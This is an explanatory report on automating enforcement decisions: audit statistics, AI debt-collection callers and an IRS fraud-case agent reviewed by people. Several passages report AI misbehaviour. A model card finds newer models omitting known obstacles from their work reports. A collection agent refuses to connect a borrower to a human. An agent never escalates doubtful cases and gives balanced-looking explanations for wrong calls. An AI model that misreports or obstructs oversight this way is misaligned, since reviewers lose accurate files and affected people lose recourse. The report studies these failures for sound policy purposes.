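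The minimum number of audits follows from a short calculation. Suppose an agency has fixed one threshold and wants 95 percent confidence that its software is wrong in no more than 1 percent of the cases beyond it. If the true error rate were 1 percent, each audit would have a 0.99 chance of finding no error, and n audits would all come back clean with probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability falls below 5 percent at n = 299:

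n = log(0.05) ÷ log(0.99) ≈ 298.1, rounded up to 299

The claim therefore needs at least about 300 audits with no errors, and more if any errors are found. A limit of 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 audits. Testing many thresholds also requires more audits, because one threshold may pass by luck. With 40 candidate thresholds for each of two automatic actions, Deng's correction raises the minimum for the first test to almost 800.

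Older audits are weaker evidence of today's error rate. If the rate might have risen by half a percentage point since the audits, they have to support a limit of 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, which takes about 600 clean results. The agency cannot determine from the audits how large this allowance should be. Deng proves that past results, however many, cannot guarantee anything about today's error rate without some assumption about how fast it can change.

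Deng tried the method on three sets of financial transactions. Software could approve a payment, block it or leave it to an analyst.

| Data | Most fraud allowed among automatic approvals | Share audited | Share automated | Share needing human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online purchases | 2% | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| European card payments | 0.1% | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 2% | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

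The last two columns add up to more than 100 percent because people also audit some of the automated cases. On one day in the online purchase data, the software approved 2,777 of 3,267 payments. Analysts had to decide the other 490 and audit 308 of the approved ones, a total of 798 reviews. The software's permission to approve payments was based on 6,643 earlier audits, which had found 85 errors.

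Deng simulated the audits without using analysts. The data sets already recorded which transactions were fraudulent, and Deng revealed a random sample of those answers after a delay. The results are therefore evidence about the statistics, but are not evidence of how real analysts would perform. They also assume that error rates had not changed since the audits. When Deng allowed for error rates rising in each period by 2.5 percent of the limit, automation fell to 5.4 percent for the purchases and the card payments and to 59.5 percent for Bitcoin.

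The most important result for enforcement is that the audits supported automatic blocking, the equivalent of an adverse action, only in the Bitcoin data. In the purchase and card data, they supported only letting payments through automatically. One likely reason is that very high scores are rare, so audits of them accumulate slowly. An agency that followed the same procedure might soon be able to close weak cases automatically but have to wait much longer before it could automate penalties.

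Auditing more cases can reduce or increase the work left to people. In a comparison using the online purchases, auditing 5 percent of cases left people with 27.0 percent of the workload, because the evidence supported less automation. Auditing 10 percent reduced their share to 23.2 percent, and auditing 30 percent raised it to 37.6 percent. For the card payments, people handled 46.0 percent of cases on average, but in at least one period in twenty they had to handle all of them. An agency that staffed for the average would run into the overflow problem, and Deng does not model queues.

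Late results would be a bigger obstacle in enforcement than in payments, because a disputed tax debt can take much longer to settle than a disputed card payment. With a 20 percent audit rate, the share of Bitcoin transactions that were automated fell from 75.3 percent to 42.4 percent when the results arrived seven periods late. Instead of waiting for appeals, an agency can have auditors establish the facts themselves, for example by asking employers for weekly pay records.

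Even a few random audits can reveal a very bad system. Michigan eventually reversed 85 percent of the fraud findings its computer had made alone. If the state had checked five of them at random by the same standard, the chance of finding nothing wrong would have been less than one in 10,000. German tax law requires this sort of random check.

### Automating only where the rules are clear

O'Herlihy and Català propose deciding by category of case whether to automate. Reddit's communities each have their own rules on top of the site's, and some are much vaguer than others. A second language model, the auditor, checks whether a decision to remove or approve a post follows from the written rules, and whether the opposite decision could also be justified. A community qualifies for automation if at least 90 percent of its audited decisions are defensible and no more than 15 percent are ambiguous.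 Decisions in all other communities go to human moderators, however confident the moderation model is.

The gate would have automated 78.6 percent of past decisions. The share of indefensible decisions falls from 5.66 percent overall to 2.72 percent in the automated part, a reduction of 52 percent. O'Herlihy and Català report a 64.9 percent reduction in risk, which their own rates do not support. They may be counting as avoided the indefensible decisions that the gate passes to moderators. Counted that way, the reduction is 62 percent, because the automated part contains about 2.1 indefensible decisions per 100 decisions overall. The 52 percent figure is fairer because a moderator may also get a difficult case wrong.

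Even that is probably optimistic. O'Herlihy and Català chose the limits using the same decisions on which they report the result. Chatrath and colleagues freeze their threshold to prevent this. A community needs only 25 audited decisions to qualify. By Deng's formula, 25 audits with no errors support an upper limit of about 11 percent on the error rate, which is above the gate's 10 percent limit. The auditor is also a language model, and its judgements agreed moderately well with those of 121 people, but on only 30 cases. Reddit had not put the gate into use.

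In another experiment, the auditor judged the same 37,286 decisions from one large community using three versions of its rules. It found 18.2 percent of the decisions ambiguous when given only the headings, and 7.4 percent when given the full text, including examples and exceptions. Clearer rules can therefore reduce an enforcement agency's need for review without any change to the model or the staff. Some vagueness is deliberate, however. The IRS's term "reasonable cause", for example, lets staff accept an excuse nobody foresaw.

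### How thresholds affect different groups

A review band can improve decisions on average while widening the gap in accuracy between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used five image and text datasets to test models that could decline the cases in which they had the least confidence. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the model answered only the half of cases with the highest confidence, instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77 to 95 percent for the next lowest. The gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On a set of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model declined more cases.

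Confident mistakes often come from a shortcut the model has learned. Doctors treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model trained to spot the fluid on X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead. It then misses patients who have not yet been treated, sometimes with high confidence. A model trained on HMRC's travel records might similarly learn to treat a departure without a recorded return as emigration. Its confidence could be highest for the Northern Irish families who came home through Dublin, and a confidence threshold would then keep their cases from reaching a reviewer.

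Jones and colleagues found that if they first trained a model to be about equally accurate for each group, letting it decline uncertain cases helped every group. This training requires data on each person's group, but the IRS can only estimate race.

An uncertainty threshold can also send some groups to review too often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers lenders whose models are less certain about some kinds of borrower because they have less data on them. Those borrowers go to manual review more often and wait longer, and their outcomes depend more on which loan officer they get. Using case studies, the paper argues that under Britain's Equality Act 2010 a neutral uncertainty threshold can amount to indirect discrimination, unless the lender shows that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The paper considers the case against the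 lender stronger if the uncertainty comes from poor calibration for one group, because the lender could have corrected the model. It describes itself as the first detailed legal analysis of the question.

They would rather show every prediction to the official and add a warning when the model is unsure. They acknowledge that this may not improve decisions. In the research they cite, most lenders' overrides were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged.

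A review protects someone who would otherwise have been penalized automatically, but it delays someone whose claim would otherwise have been approved without one, as it did for the EITC claimants who waited for their refunds during an audit. An agency should therefore count how often each group is sent to review instead of receiving an automatic penalty, and how often instead of an automatic approval.

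Review rates may be equal between groups that people expect to differ, and unequal between others. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a system that predicts how pupils will answer questions withheld about a fifth of its predictions. The rate was 19 to 22 percent for every gender, but it rose from 15 to 18 percent in the younger year groups to 22 to 29 percent in the older ones, probably because their mathematics was harder. Small groups are the hardest to check. An agency that wanted Deng's 1 percent assurance separately for ten regions would need about 300 clean audits in each.

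### What the costs leave out

The $1,000 figure for a wrongful penalty was an assumption, and the threshold depends on it. An agency that counted only its own expenses for refunds and appeals might arrive at $100, and the same formula would then let software act at a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.975. Those expenses would be lowest where people rarely appeal, so those least able to defend themselves would get the least protection. HMRC's compensation payments would be a poor basis for the figure because very few of the wrongly suspended claimants received them.

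An average also hides how differently a penalty affects people. The same penalty may annoy one household and leave another unable to pay rent. A score for the likelihood of a debt does not measure that difference, so a report of hardship has to be a separate trigger for escalation.

A person's right to notice and a chance to answer before losing anything does not depend on their score. If software penalises 1,000 people who each have a 0.975 probability of having broken a rule, about 25 of them did nothing wrong, and the money saved on reviews does not help them. People's answers are also evidence that can change the probability, so an agency that acts before hearing them is using a worse estimate than it could have had for the price of a letter.

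Discretion causes a different problem, because p is the probability that a penalty is right, which assumes that a right answer exists. Even if an agency were certain that the Australian jobseeker who overslept had no excuse, an official would still have to choose whether to stop her payment. A model trained on earlier choices would only predict what officials usually decide, and it would reproduce any prejudices in those decisions. Discretionary decisions therefore need a category trigger that sends them to a person even when the score is 1.

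## Debt collection calls: when to hand a borrower to a human collector

A large Chinese consumer lender uses limits of 300 yuan and six days to decide when a human collector contacts a borrower. It also assigned some borrowers to callers at random. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the lender's records to compare AI and human callers, and found that the humans collected more. The paper measured money repaid, so its results are little help with borrowers who are ill, cannot pay or do not owe the debt.

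### How the lender divided the calls

The company makes small online loans, mostly at 24 percent interest. It introduced AI callers in 2018 to cope with the number of cases and save on wages. Choi and colleagues studied more than 22 million overdue cases that entered collection from April 2021 to late 2022, so the software is older than the language models behind current AI agents. Borrowers easily recognised the software's voice as synthetic. It sorted each reply into one of seven categories, such as agreeing to pay, asking for more time or denying the debt, and answered from a script.

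Calls began on the second day after a missed payment. A person always called borrowers who were late for the first time. After that, if the remaining principal was 300 yuan (about $42) or less, AI callers normally kept the case permanently. Human callers took over larger debts by day six.

### Debts on either side of 300 yuan

A borrower who owes 301 yuan is much like one who owes 299, so if repayment changes abruptly at 300 yuan, the difference in caller is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. Choi and colleagues took about a million cases with 100 to 500 yuan of principal outstanding, fitted a line to the repayments on each side of the limit, and measured the gap between the lines at 300 yuan. Borrowers just above and below the limit had similar credit scores, ages and education.

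AI callers handled about 80 percent of cases above the limit on days two and three, and about 60 percent on the next two days. The comparison is therefore between leaving a debt with AI and handing it to a person within a few days. By day 30, the lender had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount from the debts it left with AI. After a year, the gap was about 5 points. It narrowed partly because the AI kept calling almost twice a day all year, while the human callers called less often over time.

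The long-run gap was widest for borrowers with poor credit scores and only about 2 points for those with good scores, who may have needed little more than a reminder.

### What a late handover costs

A randomised trial of 147,424 cases tested the time limit. Each month the company selected a random tenth of the borrowers who were late for the second time and owed more than 300 yuan. AI callers contacted half of them on days two to five, and people took over afterwards. The other half received calls only from people.

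The table shows the share of the overdue amount the lender had collected in each comparison. Later repayments count for slightly less because the calculation discounts them at 24 percent a year.

| Days overdue | Near 300 yuan: AI throughout | Near 300 yuan: people by day six | Trial: AI, then people | Trial: people throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.8% | 46.8% | 38.9% | 51.0% |
| 10 | 58.1% | 65.8% | 61.2% | 63.5% |
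| 30 | 73.3% | 82.4% | 73.4% | 74.1% |
| 360 | 82.8% | 87.5% | 80.2% | 80.9% |

In the trial, the AI callers were 12 percentage points behind the human callers by day five. Once people took over, the gap fell to 2 points on day ten and 0.8 on day thirty, then barely narrowed further. After a year, the remaining gap was worth about 10 yuan ($1.50) on the average overdue payment of roughly 1,520 yuan. A lender that lets software make the first calls therefore loses very little of the original payment if people take over within a week.

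The lender may lose more on later payments. Of the borrowers who had started with AI, 62.7 percent missed their next monthly payment, compared with 60.4 percent of the others, and the gap was still 1.3 percentage points at the twelfth payment. Choi and colleagues think contact with the AI alienated borrowers from the company. To test whether any weak first call does lasting harm, they looked at borrowers whose first call came at a weekend or from a junior collector. These borrowers paid 1 to 2 points less on the first day, but the difference disappeared within days. However, those handicaps were much smaller than having an AI caller, so a person as ineffective as the AI might have done equally lasting damage.

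Credit scores don't give a simple rule for who should get a human collector first. The lender lost most on borrowers with poor scores when AI kept a case permanently, but when people took over on day six, the small permanent loss was largest among borrowers with good scores.

### Why people collected more

On the first day of calls, 65 percent of borrowers who answered a human caller promised to pay, against 44 percent of those who answered the AI. Of the borrowers who promised the AI they would pay, 34 percent paid the same day, compared with 54 percent of those who promised a person, although a promise to a person could allow payment until the end of the next day. Borrowers may feel less obliged to keep their word to a machine. Human callers also talked for longer, an average of 47 seconds against 28, which suggests they coped better with questions and complications.

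Human collectors also called more often, but Choi and colleagues attribute only 1.7 points of the 8.8-point gap on the first day to the shorter intervals between human calls.

Some of the human advantage came from embarrassing borrowers in front of people they knew. Each borrower had named two "emergency contacts", typically parents or colleagues, and human callers rang them more often than the AI did. Before April 2022 the AI was 13.3 points behind by day four. The company then stopped both kinds of caller from ringing these contacts before day five, and the gap averaged 9.4 points. (The AI software had also improved in the meantime, so the new policy may not explain the whole change.)

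Lenders in other countries could not legally copy everything the Chinese lender did. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) reports that in Thailand, a collector who reaches anyone other than the debtor may not disclose the debt. It also notes that American rules presume harassment when a collector places more than seven calls in seven days, whereas the Chinese lender's human callers rang each borrower about six times on the first day.

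### When a human caller is worth the wages

The commercial reason for a money limit is that a minute of a collector's time costs the same whatever the size of the debt. The lender's human callers cost 1.16 yuan in fixed pay for each minute of calls in the early days. Near the 300-yuan limit, the average overdue payment was about 143 yuan, so the human callers' advantage of 4.6 percentage points after a year is worth 6.6 yuan, enough to pay for less than six minutes of calls. If the same advantage held for the trial's average payment of 1,520 yuan, it would be worth 70 yuan, enough for about an hour.

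When Choi and colleagues subtracted all wages and commissions, the AI's disadvantage on the small debts was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. In the trial, starting with AI still cost the lender 0.4 percent of the overdue money after a year. Neither result accounts for the cost of recruiting and training collectors or of developing the software.

The 300-yuan limit therefore makes sense for the lender, but a borrower who owes 250 yuan and has a good reason not to pay may never get a call from a person. Repayment measures the lender's interest and can rise while borrowers become worse off. Following its script, the AI told people without money that they could borrow from family or friends. Those who did so to repay the lender counted as successes, although they had only exchanged one debt for another. People who paid money they did not owe were also counted as successes.

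### Callers built on language models

The 9-point gap is a poor guide to how today's AI callers would perform, because they can respond to what a borrower says without sorting it into one of seven categories. But the lender's upgrades suggest that better software may add less than it first appears to. In late 2021, a newer version collected 3 points more by day five than the spring version had. On day six, when people took over, the difference shrank to a statistically insignificant 1.2 points, so the newer version had mostly collected money that people would have collected a day later.

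A more natural voice may not remove borrowers' resistance either. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Luo and colleagues in which AI callers who didn't disclose that they were AI were as effective as proficient human staff at selling loan renewals. Disclosing it at the start of the call reduced their success rate by 80 percent. The EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are talking to an AI system.

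The results published in 2026 for newer AI callers don't compare repayment with a human group. The South African collection company Nutun says its AI agent, Zoey, made more than 1.8 million calls in a month and collected almost 7 million rand (Cline, *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month*, 2026). That is less than 4 rand a call, and nobody knows how much of the money human collectors would have collected or how much borrowers would have paid anyway.

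*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that helps customers of the bank Nubank arrange instalments on overdue personal loans. The agent's satisfaction score, based on whether customers would recommend the service, rose by 40 points in an online test but remained 23.6 points below that of human experts, the largest gap among the bank's five agents. The true gap may be larger, because the agents pass conversations they can't handle to people, who therefore get the harder cases.

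Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues tested whether a Thai AI agent follows required procedure, such as confirming that it has reached the debtor before mentioning the debt. The agent can speak only sentences that the creditor has approved. Training raised its score from 15 to 40 out of 43 scripted scenarios. An audit then found 11 defects in the written specification. The tests could not detect three of them because the tests were based on that same specification. DEWR's tests of the jobseeker software had a similar weakness.

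### Choosing whom to call

Software can be better than people at deciding which borrowers to call, even if it is worse at persuading them. Yijun Zhou's *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* (2024) describes an experiment that Zhou analysed with Qingchen Wang, which a Dutch collection agency began in June 2020. The agency randomly divided 7,839 borrowers into two groups. Collection officers chose whom to call in a group of 3,885, and an algorithm chose in the other group of 3,954. The same human team called both groups, so any difference in results came from the choice of whom to call.

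The algorithm achieved higher repayment with fewer calls, which is better for borrowers than higher repayment alone because fewer of them had to deal with a collector. The agency designed the experiment itself, and Zhou registered it more than three years after it ended, so the registration is not evidence that the measures of success were chosen in advance.

Much of the algorithm's information came from notes that collectors had typed after earlier conversations. An agency that replaced its collectors with AI callers would need them to keep equally useful notes. The Chinese AI also relied heavily on warnings about the consequences of not paying, but the study found that discussing those consequences had little effect on repayment, as Boltz points out in *Law Review (Economics)* (2024), a commentary for bankruptcy lawyers.

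The Chinese lender's internal research found that skill in selecting cases explained little of the difference between its human callers, so choosing well seems to have mattered less there. The two experiments don't conflict. An agency could let an algorithm choose the borrowers and have people talk to them. Neither choosing borrowers nor talking to them includes establishing whether they owe the money.

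### Feeling judged

Part of what makes human collectors effective may also make them unpleasant to deal with. In *AI in Debt Collection*, Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026) had 3,514 people from eleven European countries read the script of a call with either a human or an AI assistant. Their model predicts that 19 percent of readers would feel judged by the person and 11 percent by the AI. Readers found the person slightly fairer (90 percent against 87) and more empathetic (79 against 75), and trusted the information from both about equally.

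The participants read about somebody else's debt and did not need any experience of debt collection. In the script, the debtor called the agency to ask to pay in instalments, and the agency agreed. The debtor waited on hold for ten minutes in the human script and ten seconds in the AI script, according to Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors*. This difference could have affected the ratings. Two of the three researchers work for PAIR Finance, a German debt collection company.

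The result is still plausible, and it fits the weaker promises in China. If borrowers repay partly to avoid shame in front of a human collector, the lender's gain comes with a harm to them that repayment figures don't measure. Some may find it easier to tell a machine that they have lost their job, but this helps them only if the lender then handles their debt differently.

### Events that call for a person

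When a borrower told the Chinese lender's AI that they were in hospital, it was scripted to express sympathy and then ask whether they could pay now. *A Diverse and Effective Retrieval-Based Debt Collection System with Expert Knowledge* (2025), which uses a language model to write scripts based on a major bank's calls, recommends much the same for unemployment, with empathy first and then the standard strategy. The AI should instead hand the call to a human collector whenever a borrower reports illness or hardship, disputes the debt or asks to settle for less, whatever the amount owed.

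Disputes are the clearest case for handing a borrower to a human collector, because the borrower may owe nothing. An AI agent called Eve rang a man in Seattle about $266 he had owed a former landlord. He had settled with a collection agency five months earlier, Knibbs reports in *AI Is Taking Over the Most Cursed Job in the World* (2026). Eve at first refused to connect him to a person, according to Futurism's *Debt Collectors Are Being Replaced With AI Agents*. The person he eventually reached confirmed that he had settled the debt.

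The US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act gives people 30 days from the collector's notice to dispute a debt in writing. If they do, the collector must stop collecting until it has sent verification. A dispute by telephone does not trigger this duty, and the Act mostly covers companies that collect for others, not lenders collecting their own debts. Britain's consumer credit regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, has a broader rule that requires both lenders and collectors to suspend recovery when a customer disputes a debt on grounds that may be valid.

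American and British rules differ more on hardship. American federal law gives borrowers no general right to easier terms on consumer debts, so lenders there largely decide for themselves whether to hand a borrower who has lost a job to a human collector. The British regulator requires firms to show forbearance to customers in arrears, for example by accepting lower payments, and to pause collection for a reasonable period while a customer or debt adviser works out a repayment plan. In England and Wales, people who go to a debt adviser can also get 60 days' protection from most interest, charges and enforcement.

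Illness can leave someone unable to deal with a debt. British firms must have procedures for treating vulnerable customers fairly, and the 60-day protection lasts longer for people receiving mental health crisis treatment. American collectors may not call at a time or place they know is inconvenient, and a borrower who says she is in hospital has probably told them that a call is inconvenient.

These rules mainly require the collector to stop or make allowances, and don't require a person to take the call. The AI agent could therefore pause collection as soon as a borrower mentions one of these events, and a person could decide whether and how to resume. Some borrowers will invent an illness to end the calls, but a month's pause on a 250-yuan debt costs the lender only 5 yuan in interest at 24 percent a year.

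The agent first has to recognise the event that calls for a handover. John McNamara, a former US consumer finance official who helped write the federal collection rules, now works for a company that sells AI tools to collectors. He warns in Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI in Debt Collection* that software may miss the legal significance of what a consumer says. For example, "Ring me again and this phone goes in the river" is probably a request to stop phoning, which American collectors must respect. Nubank's agents hand over when they are unsure, lack data or meet a situation outside their instructions. An agent that confidently misunderstands a remark would not notice any of these conditions, so borrowers also need to be able to reach a person just by asking.

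An agent can work out instalments from terms the lender has already approved, as Nubank's does, but whether to accept half the debt now as a settlement is a discretionary decision. The lender also cannot see what the borrower can really afford, an imbalance of information that *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) treats as the central difficulty in modelling such talks. Someone with authority to accept the offer should reply, because a company may have to honour what its software says. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues cite a tribunal that held a company liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Once the borrower has paid, the lender must record the settlement where the next caller, human or AI, will see it, since Eve apparently had no such record.

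## The American tax agency's AI agent: the machine prepares the file and a person decides

On November 13, 2026, Jim Clifford, the IRS's director of return integrity and compliance services, described a pilot in which an AI agent works through a suspected fraud case and then hands it to an employee, who decides. He said that people would always make the judgements. This is far more cautious than the system in Michigan, where a program closed cases with fraud findings at night. But the employee decides from a file that the agent has prepared, so how much this protects a taxpayer depends on what the agent puts in the file and whether the employee looks beyond it.

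### What the agent would do

The IRS already uses machine-learning models to look for anomalies in tax returns, according to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*. It then compares the flagged returns with other data to see which carry a high risk of identity theft or fraud. Once the taxpayer has replied, Clifford wants the agent to "review the response, summarize it, build a case" and pass the case to an employee when it is ready for a decision.

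He described this as clerical work, such as organising letters and reading the pages people send. Some of it is, but summarising a reply requires deciding what it means. If the agent recorded the warehouse worker's excuse about an old address as a dispute over the debt, the employee would start by looking into the wrong question.

Clifford gave no date for deployment, but he expects the IRS to extend the agent to other areas once tests succeed. He spoke of routine audit steps as well as fraud cases, so the arrangement could eventually affect many people not suspected of fraud.

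He also said that the IRS is 99 percent accurate in stopping attempted refund fraud by identity thieves. That figure does not show how many honest people the models flag. Suppose 1,000 of a million returns are fraudulent, and the models stop 990 of them but also flag 2,000 honest returns. The IRS could claim 99 percent accuracy, although two thirds of the people it flagged had done nothing wrong. The agent would read replies from these people too.

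### Fewer employees and more AI

The IRS workforce fell from about 103,000 to 77,000 between January and May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026). FedScoop, citing the inspector general's findings, reported that the agency lost 30 percent of its workforce and 42 percent of its IT staff over the first year of President Trump's second term. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the agency hired more than 4,000 people in 2026 but its headcount barely changed. Treasury leaders expect AI to help make up for the cuts and improve tax collection (TIGTA, 2025).

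The IRS had 225 AI uses in its internal inventory in December 2025, up from 126 that June. Outsiders can see only some of them, because agencies may leave sensitive uses and some research projects off their public lists. The list published in January 2026 had 61 IRS entries, and FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* found two AI agents among them. One would check the code behind the agency's cloud systems, and the other would decide where to send taxpayers' scanned mail. Neither worked on fraud cases. GAO found that even the internal inventory omitted several AI tools bought to help build criminal cases.

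In September 2026 the inspector general reported on five AI systems that help the IRS choose which cases to work on. The federal government classes them as high-impact, and agencies had until April 2026 to assess the purpose, data quality and likely effects of such systems or stop using them. Two of the five had no documented impact assessment, and the IRS had assessed the other three under older guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. Four had no records of data testing. Staff told the inspector general that they had checked the data, but managers had not made written procedures a priority, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. All five systems draw on a data warehouse that, according to its web page, users should not rely on in place of the original records for operational decisions.

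Without an assessment, an employee who receives a flagged case may have no way to learn how often such flags are wrong, even if the system works well. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026, the month Clifford described the agent.

The agency has also lost many of the people who could oversee such tools. The Chief Technology Officer's AI team had lost half its staff by May 2025 and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says*. One official told GAO that the IRS might shelve a model for flagging audits because it could run out of people to do them.

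The staff shortage affects how the IRS uses the time the agent saves. Suppose an employee spends 30 minutes on a case, 20 of them reading the reply. If the agent did the reading, the employee could decide 48 cases in an eight-hour day instead of 16. An agency that has lost a quarter of its workforce has a strong reason to ask for 48, which would leave employees no time to read the replies themselves.

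### When a page is missing from the summary

Kerry Thornhill, who researches how people can challenge institutions' decisions, gives an invented example in Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026). The IRS holds a woman's return until it can confirm who she is. She replies that she moved in March and attaches her employer's letter, her lease and a utility bill. The agent summarizes this as "address documents provided". An employee with many more cases waiting reads only the summary and does not lift the hold. The IRS tells the woman only that her answer was not enough to settle the matter.

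A person with authority formally made that decision, but the agent had largely determined the outcome when it reduced three documents to three words. Clifford has not said publicly whether employees will get the original pages or only the summary, whether the IRS will keep the summaries, or how it will notice if something is missing.

A page can go missing before the agent reads anything, for example if the mail-routing tool sends it to the wrong office. The agent may also fail to open a scanned file, or read it and leave it out as unimportant. The employee can't distinguish any of these cases from one in which the taxpayer never sent the page.

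Newer models are not necessarily better at admitting such problems. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than the earlier GPT-6 Astra (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The omissions increased in two tests and concerned obstacles that had blocked the work, such as a missing file. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduce them. In a tax case, an agent that behaved this way and could not open the employer's letter would finish the summary without it and present the file as complete.

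The IRS has not named the model behind its agent, and instructions like OpenAI's might work for that agent too. But both models did about as well as their predecessor on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, so an agency could upgrade because the overall results were good and get an agent that reports fewer of its own failures. The agency would have to test for omissions again with every new version.

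Missing pages are also likely to hurt honest taxpayers more than dishonest ones. The evidence against a taxpayer comes from the IRS's own data, which is in the system before the agent starts, while the innocent explanation usually arrives in the taxpayer's reply. If the agent loses part of that reply, the file still contains the evidence but is missing the explanation.

Even a good employee could not make up for documents missing from the file. If an employee judged every file perfectly but the agent left a decisive document out of 2 percent of them, up to 2 percent of the decisions would be wrong, and anyone who compared the decisions with the files would find no mistakes. A supervisor who had to approve a penalty in writing would be working from the same incomplete file.

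Tired employees also skip pages, and the agent may miss less than they do. A fair comparison would give both the same replies and count what each missed. Testers would also need to check whether the agent kept missing the same kind of document, such as handwritten letters from landlords, because those errors would repeatedly affect the same kind of taxpayer.

### An agent's record on doubtful fraud cases

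The IRS has published no results from its pilot. The closest experiment is small and uses simulated mobile-money payments. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) gave an AI agent 60 transactions, half of them fraudulent, that a conventional scoring model had scored between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent could look up the transaction, the score and the main reasons for it, the accounts' other transactions, and similar past cases. It then had to label each transaction as fraud or not fraud, or escalate it to a person, and explain its choice in writing.

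The agent was right in 39 cases, but it would have been right in 43 if it had treated every score of 0.5 or more as fraud. It departed from that rule eight times, correcting two mistakes and making six new ones.

The agent's explanations did not show which of its decisions were wrong. In one case, a fraudulent withdrawal of about 412,000 had a score of 0.677, and the receiving account had taken transfers from nine different senders. The agent described the score as its strongest evidence and noted that nine senders could be suspicious, but it cleared the withdrawal because the nearest legitimate example was more similar than the nearest fraudulent one. An employee who read only this explanation would have seen what looked like a balanced account of the evidence.

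The gap between 39 and 43 is weaker evidence against the agent than it looks. If each of the eight departures from the score had been a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as six to two would turn up 29 percent of the time. In all eight, the agent cleared a transaction that the score had marked as fraud, so the two corrections spared honest customers and the six new errors let fraud through. At the costs assumed earlier for penalties, $1,000 for a wrongful one and $200 for a missed case, the departures would have saved $2,000 and cost $1,200. An agency that cared mainly about avoiding wrongful actions might prefer this agent to the score.

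Sharma also used Llama 3.3 70B, which is well behind today's best models, so current models may do better on such cases. The sample was also balanced, unlike real casework. Fraud made up only about 0.2 percent of the transactions that were difficult for Sharma's basic model.

More worryingly, the agent never passed any of the 60 cases to a person, although it was free to do so, every case was doubtful, and it got 21 wrong. Sharma therefore tried a rule that did not depend on the agent's own doubts. The rule escalated a case if the agent disagreed with the score and the score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. It sent two cases to a person, both of them errors, but missed the other 19 errors. Sharma had also devised the rule after looking at the same 60 cases, so it might do worse on new ones.

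Sending all eight disagreements to a person would have caught the six new errors, and the person would also have reviewed two correct answers. It would still have missed 15 cases in which the agent and the score were both wrong. The agent had seen the score before it answered, so its agreement was not independent. The IRS's agent will similarly start from returns that a model has already marked as suspicious.

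The hospital-records test by Chatrath and colleagues handles uncertainty more explicitly by letting agents answer that the data is insufficient or the case is medically ambiguous. Agents must also cite the records they relied on. The test checks whether they found the necessary evidence, because an agent can reach the right answer by an unsound shortcut. An agency could judge a tax agent's files the same way, counting a correct recommendation as a failure if the agent ignored half of the reply.

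### How well people review a machine's work

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee these systems. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they don't reliably notice an algorithm's mistakes and often overrule it when it is right. He also argues that the policies make it easier to adopt a faulty system, since an agency can blame the person overseeing it when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the proposed kind of oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review.

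On this view, Clifford's assurance that people will make the judgements is a prediction that the IRS should test. A pilot is a good time to do so, because the agency can still compare different ways of presenting a case. But Green's proposal has a practical difficulty, because evidence from a small pilot may not hold at scale. HMRC's travel-data exercise had a successful pilot but no longer included a payroll check when it was expanded.

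Experiments have produced conflicting evidence on how common automation bias is. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for it in three studies in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert, even when other information contradicted it. This is somewhat reassuring, but people could still trust both too much. The study of civil servants also took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which had given Dutch officials unusually good reason to be wary of algorithms.

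Other professionals have been less watchful. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair. Human oversight therefore failed to stop the discrimination it is supposed to prevent.

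A trial with doctors is closer to the IRS's plan because the advice came from a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan written case descriptions and the model's recommendations. The researchers put deliberate errors into some of the recommendations for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, against 85 percent for the others, although all of them had been trained to use AI. The trial was small, but the doctors had the case descriptions and could have ignored the advice, while an IRS employee with only a summary would have less information.

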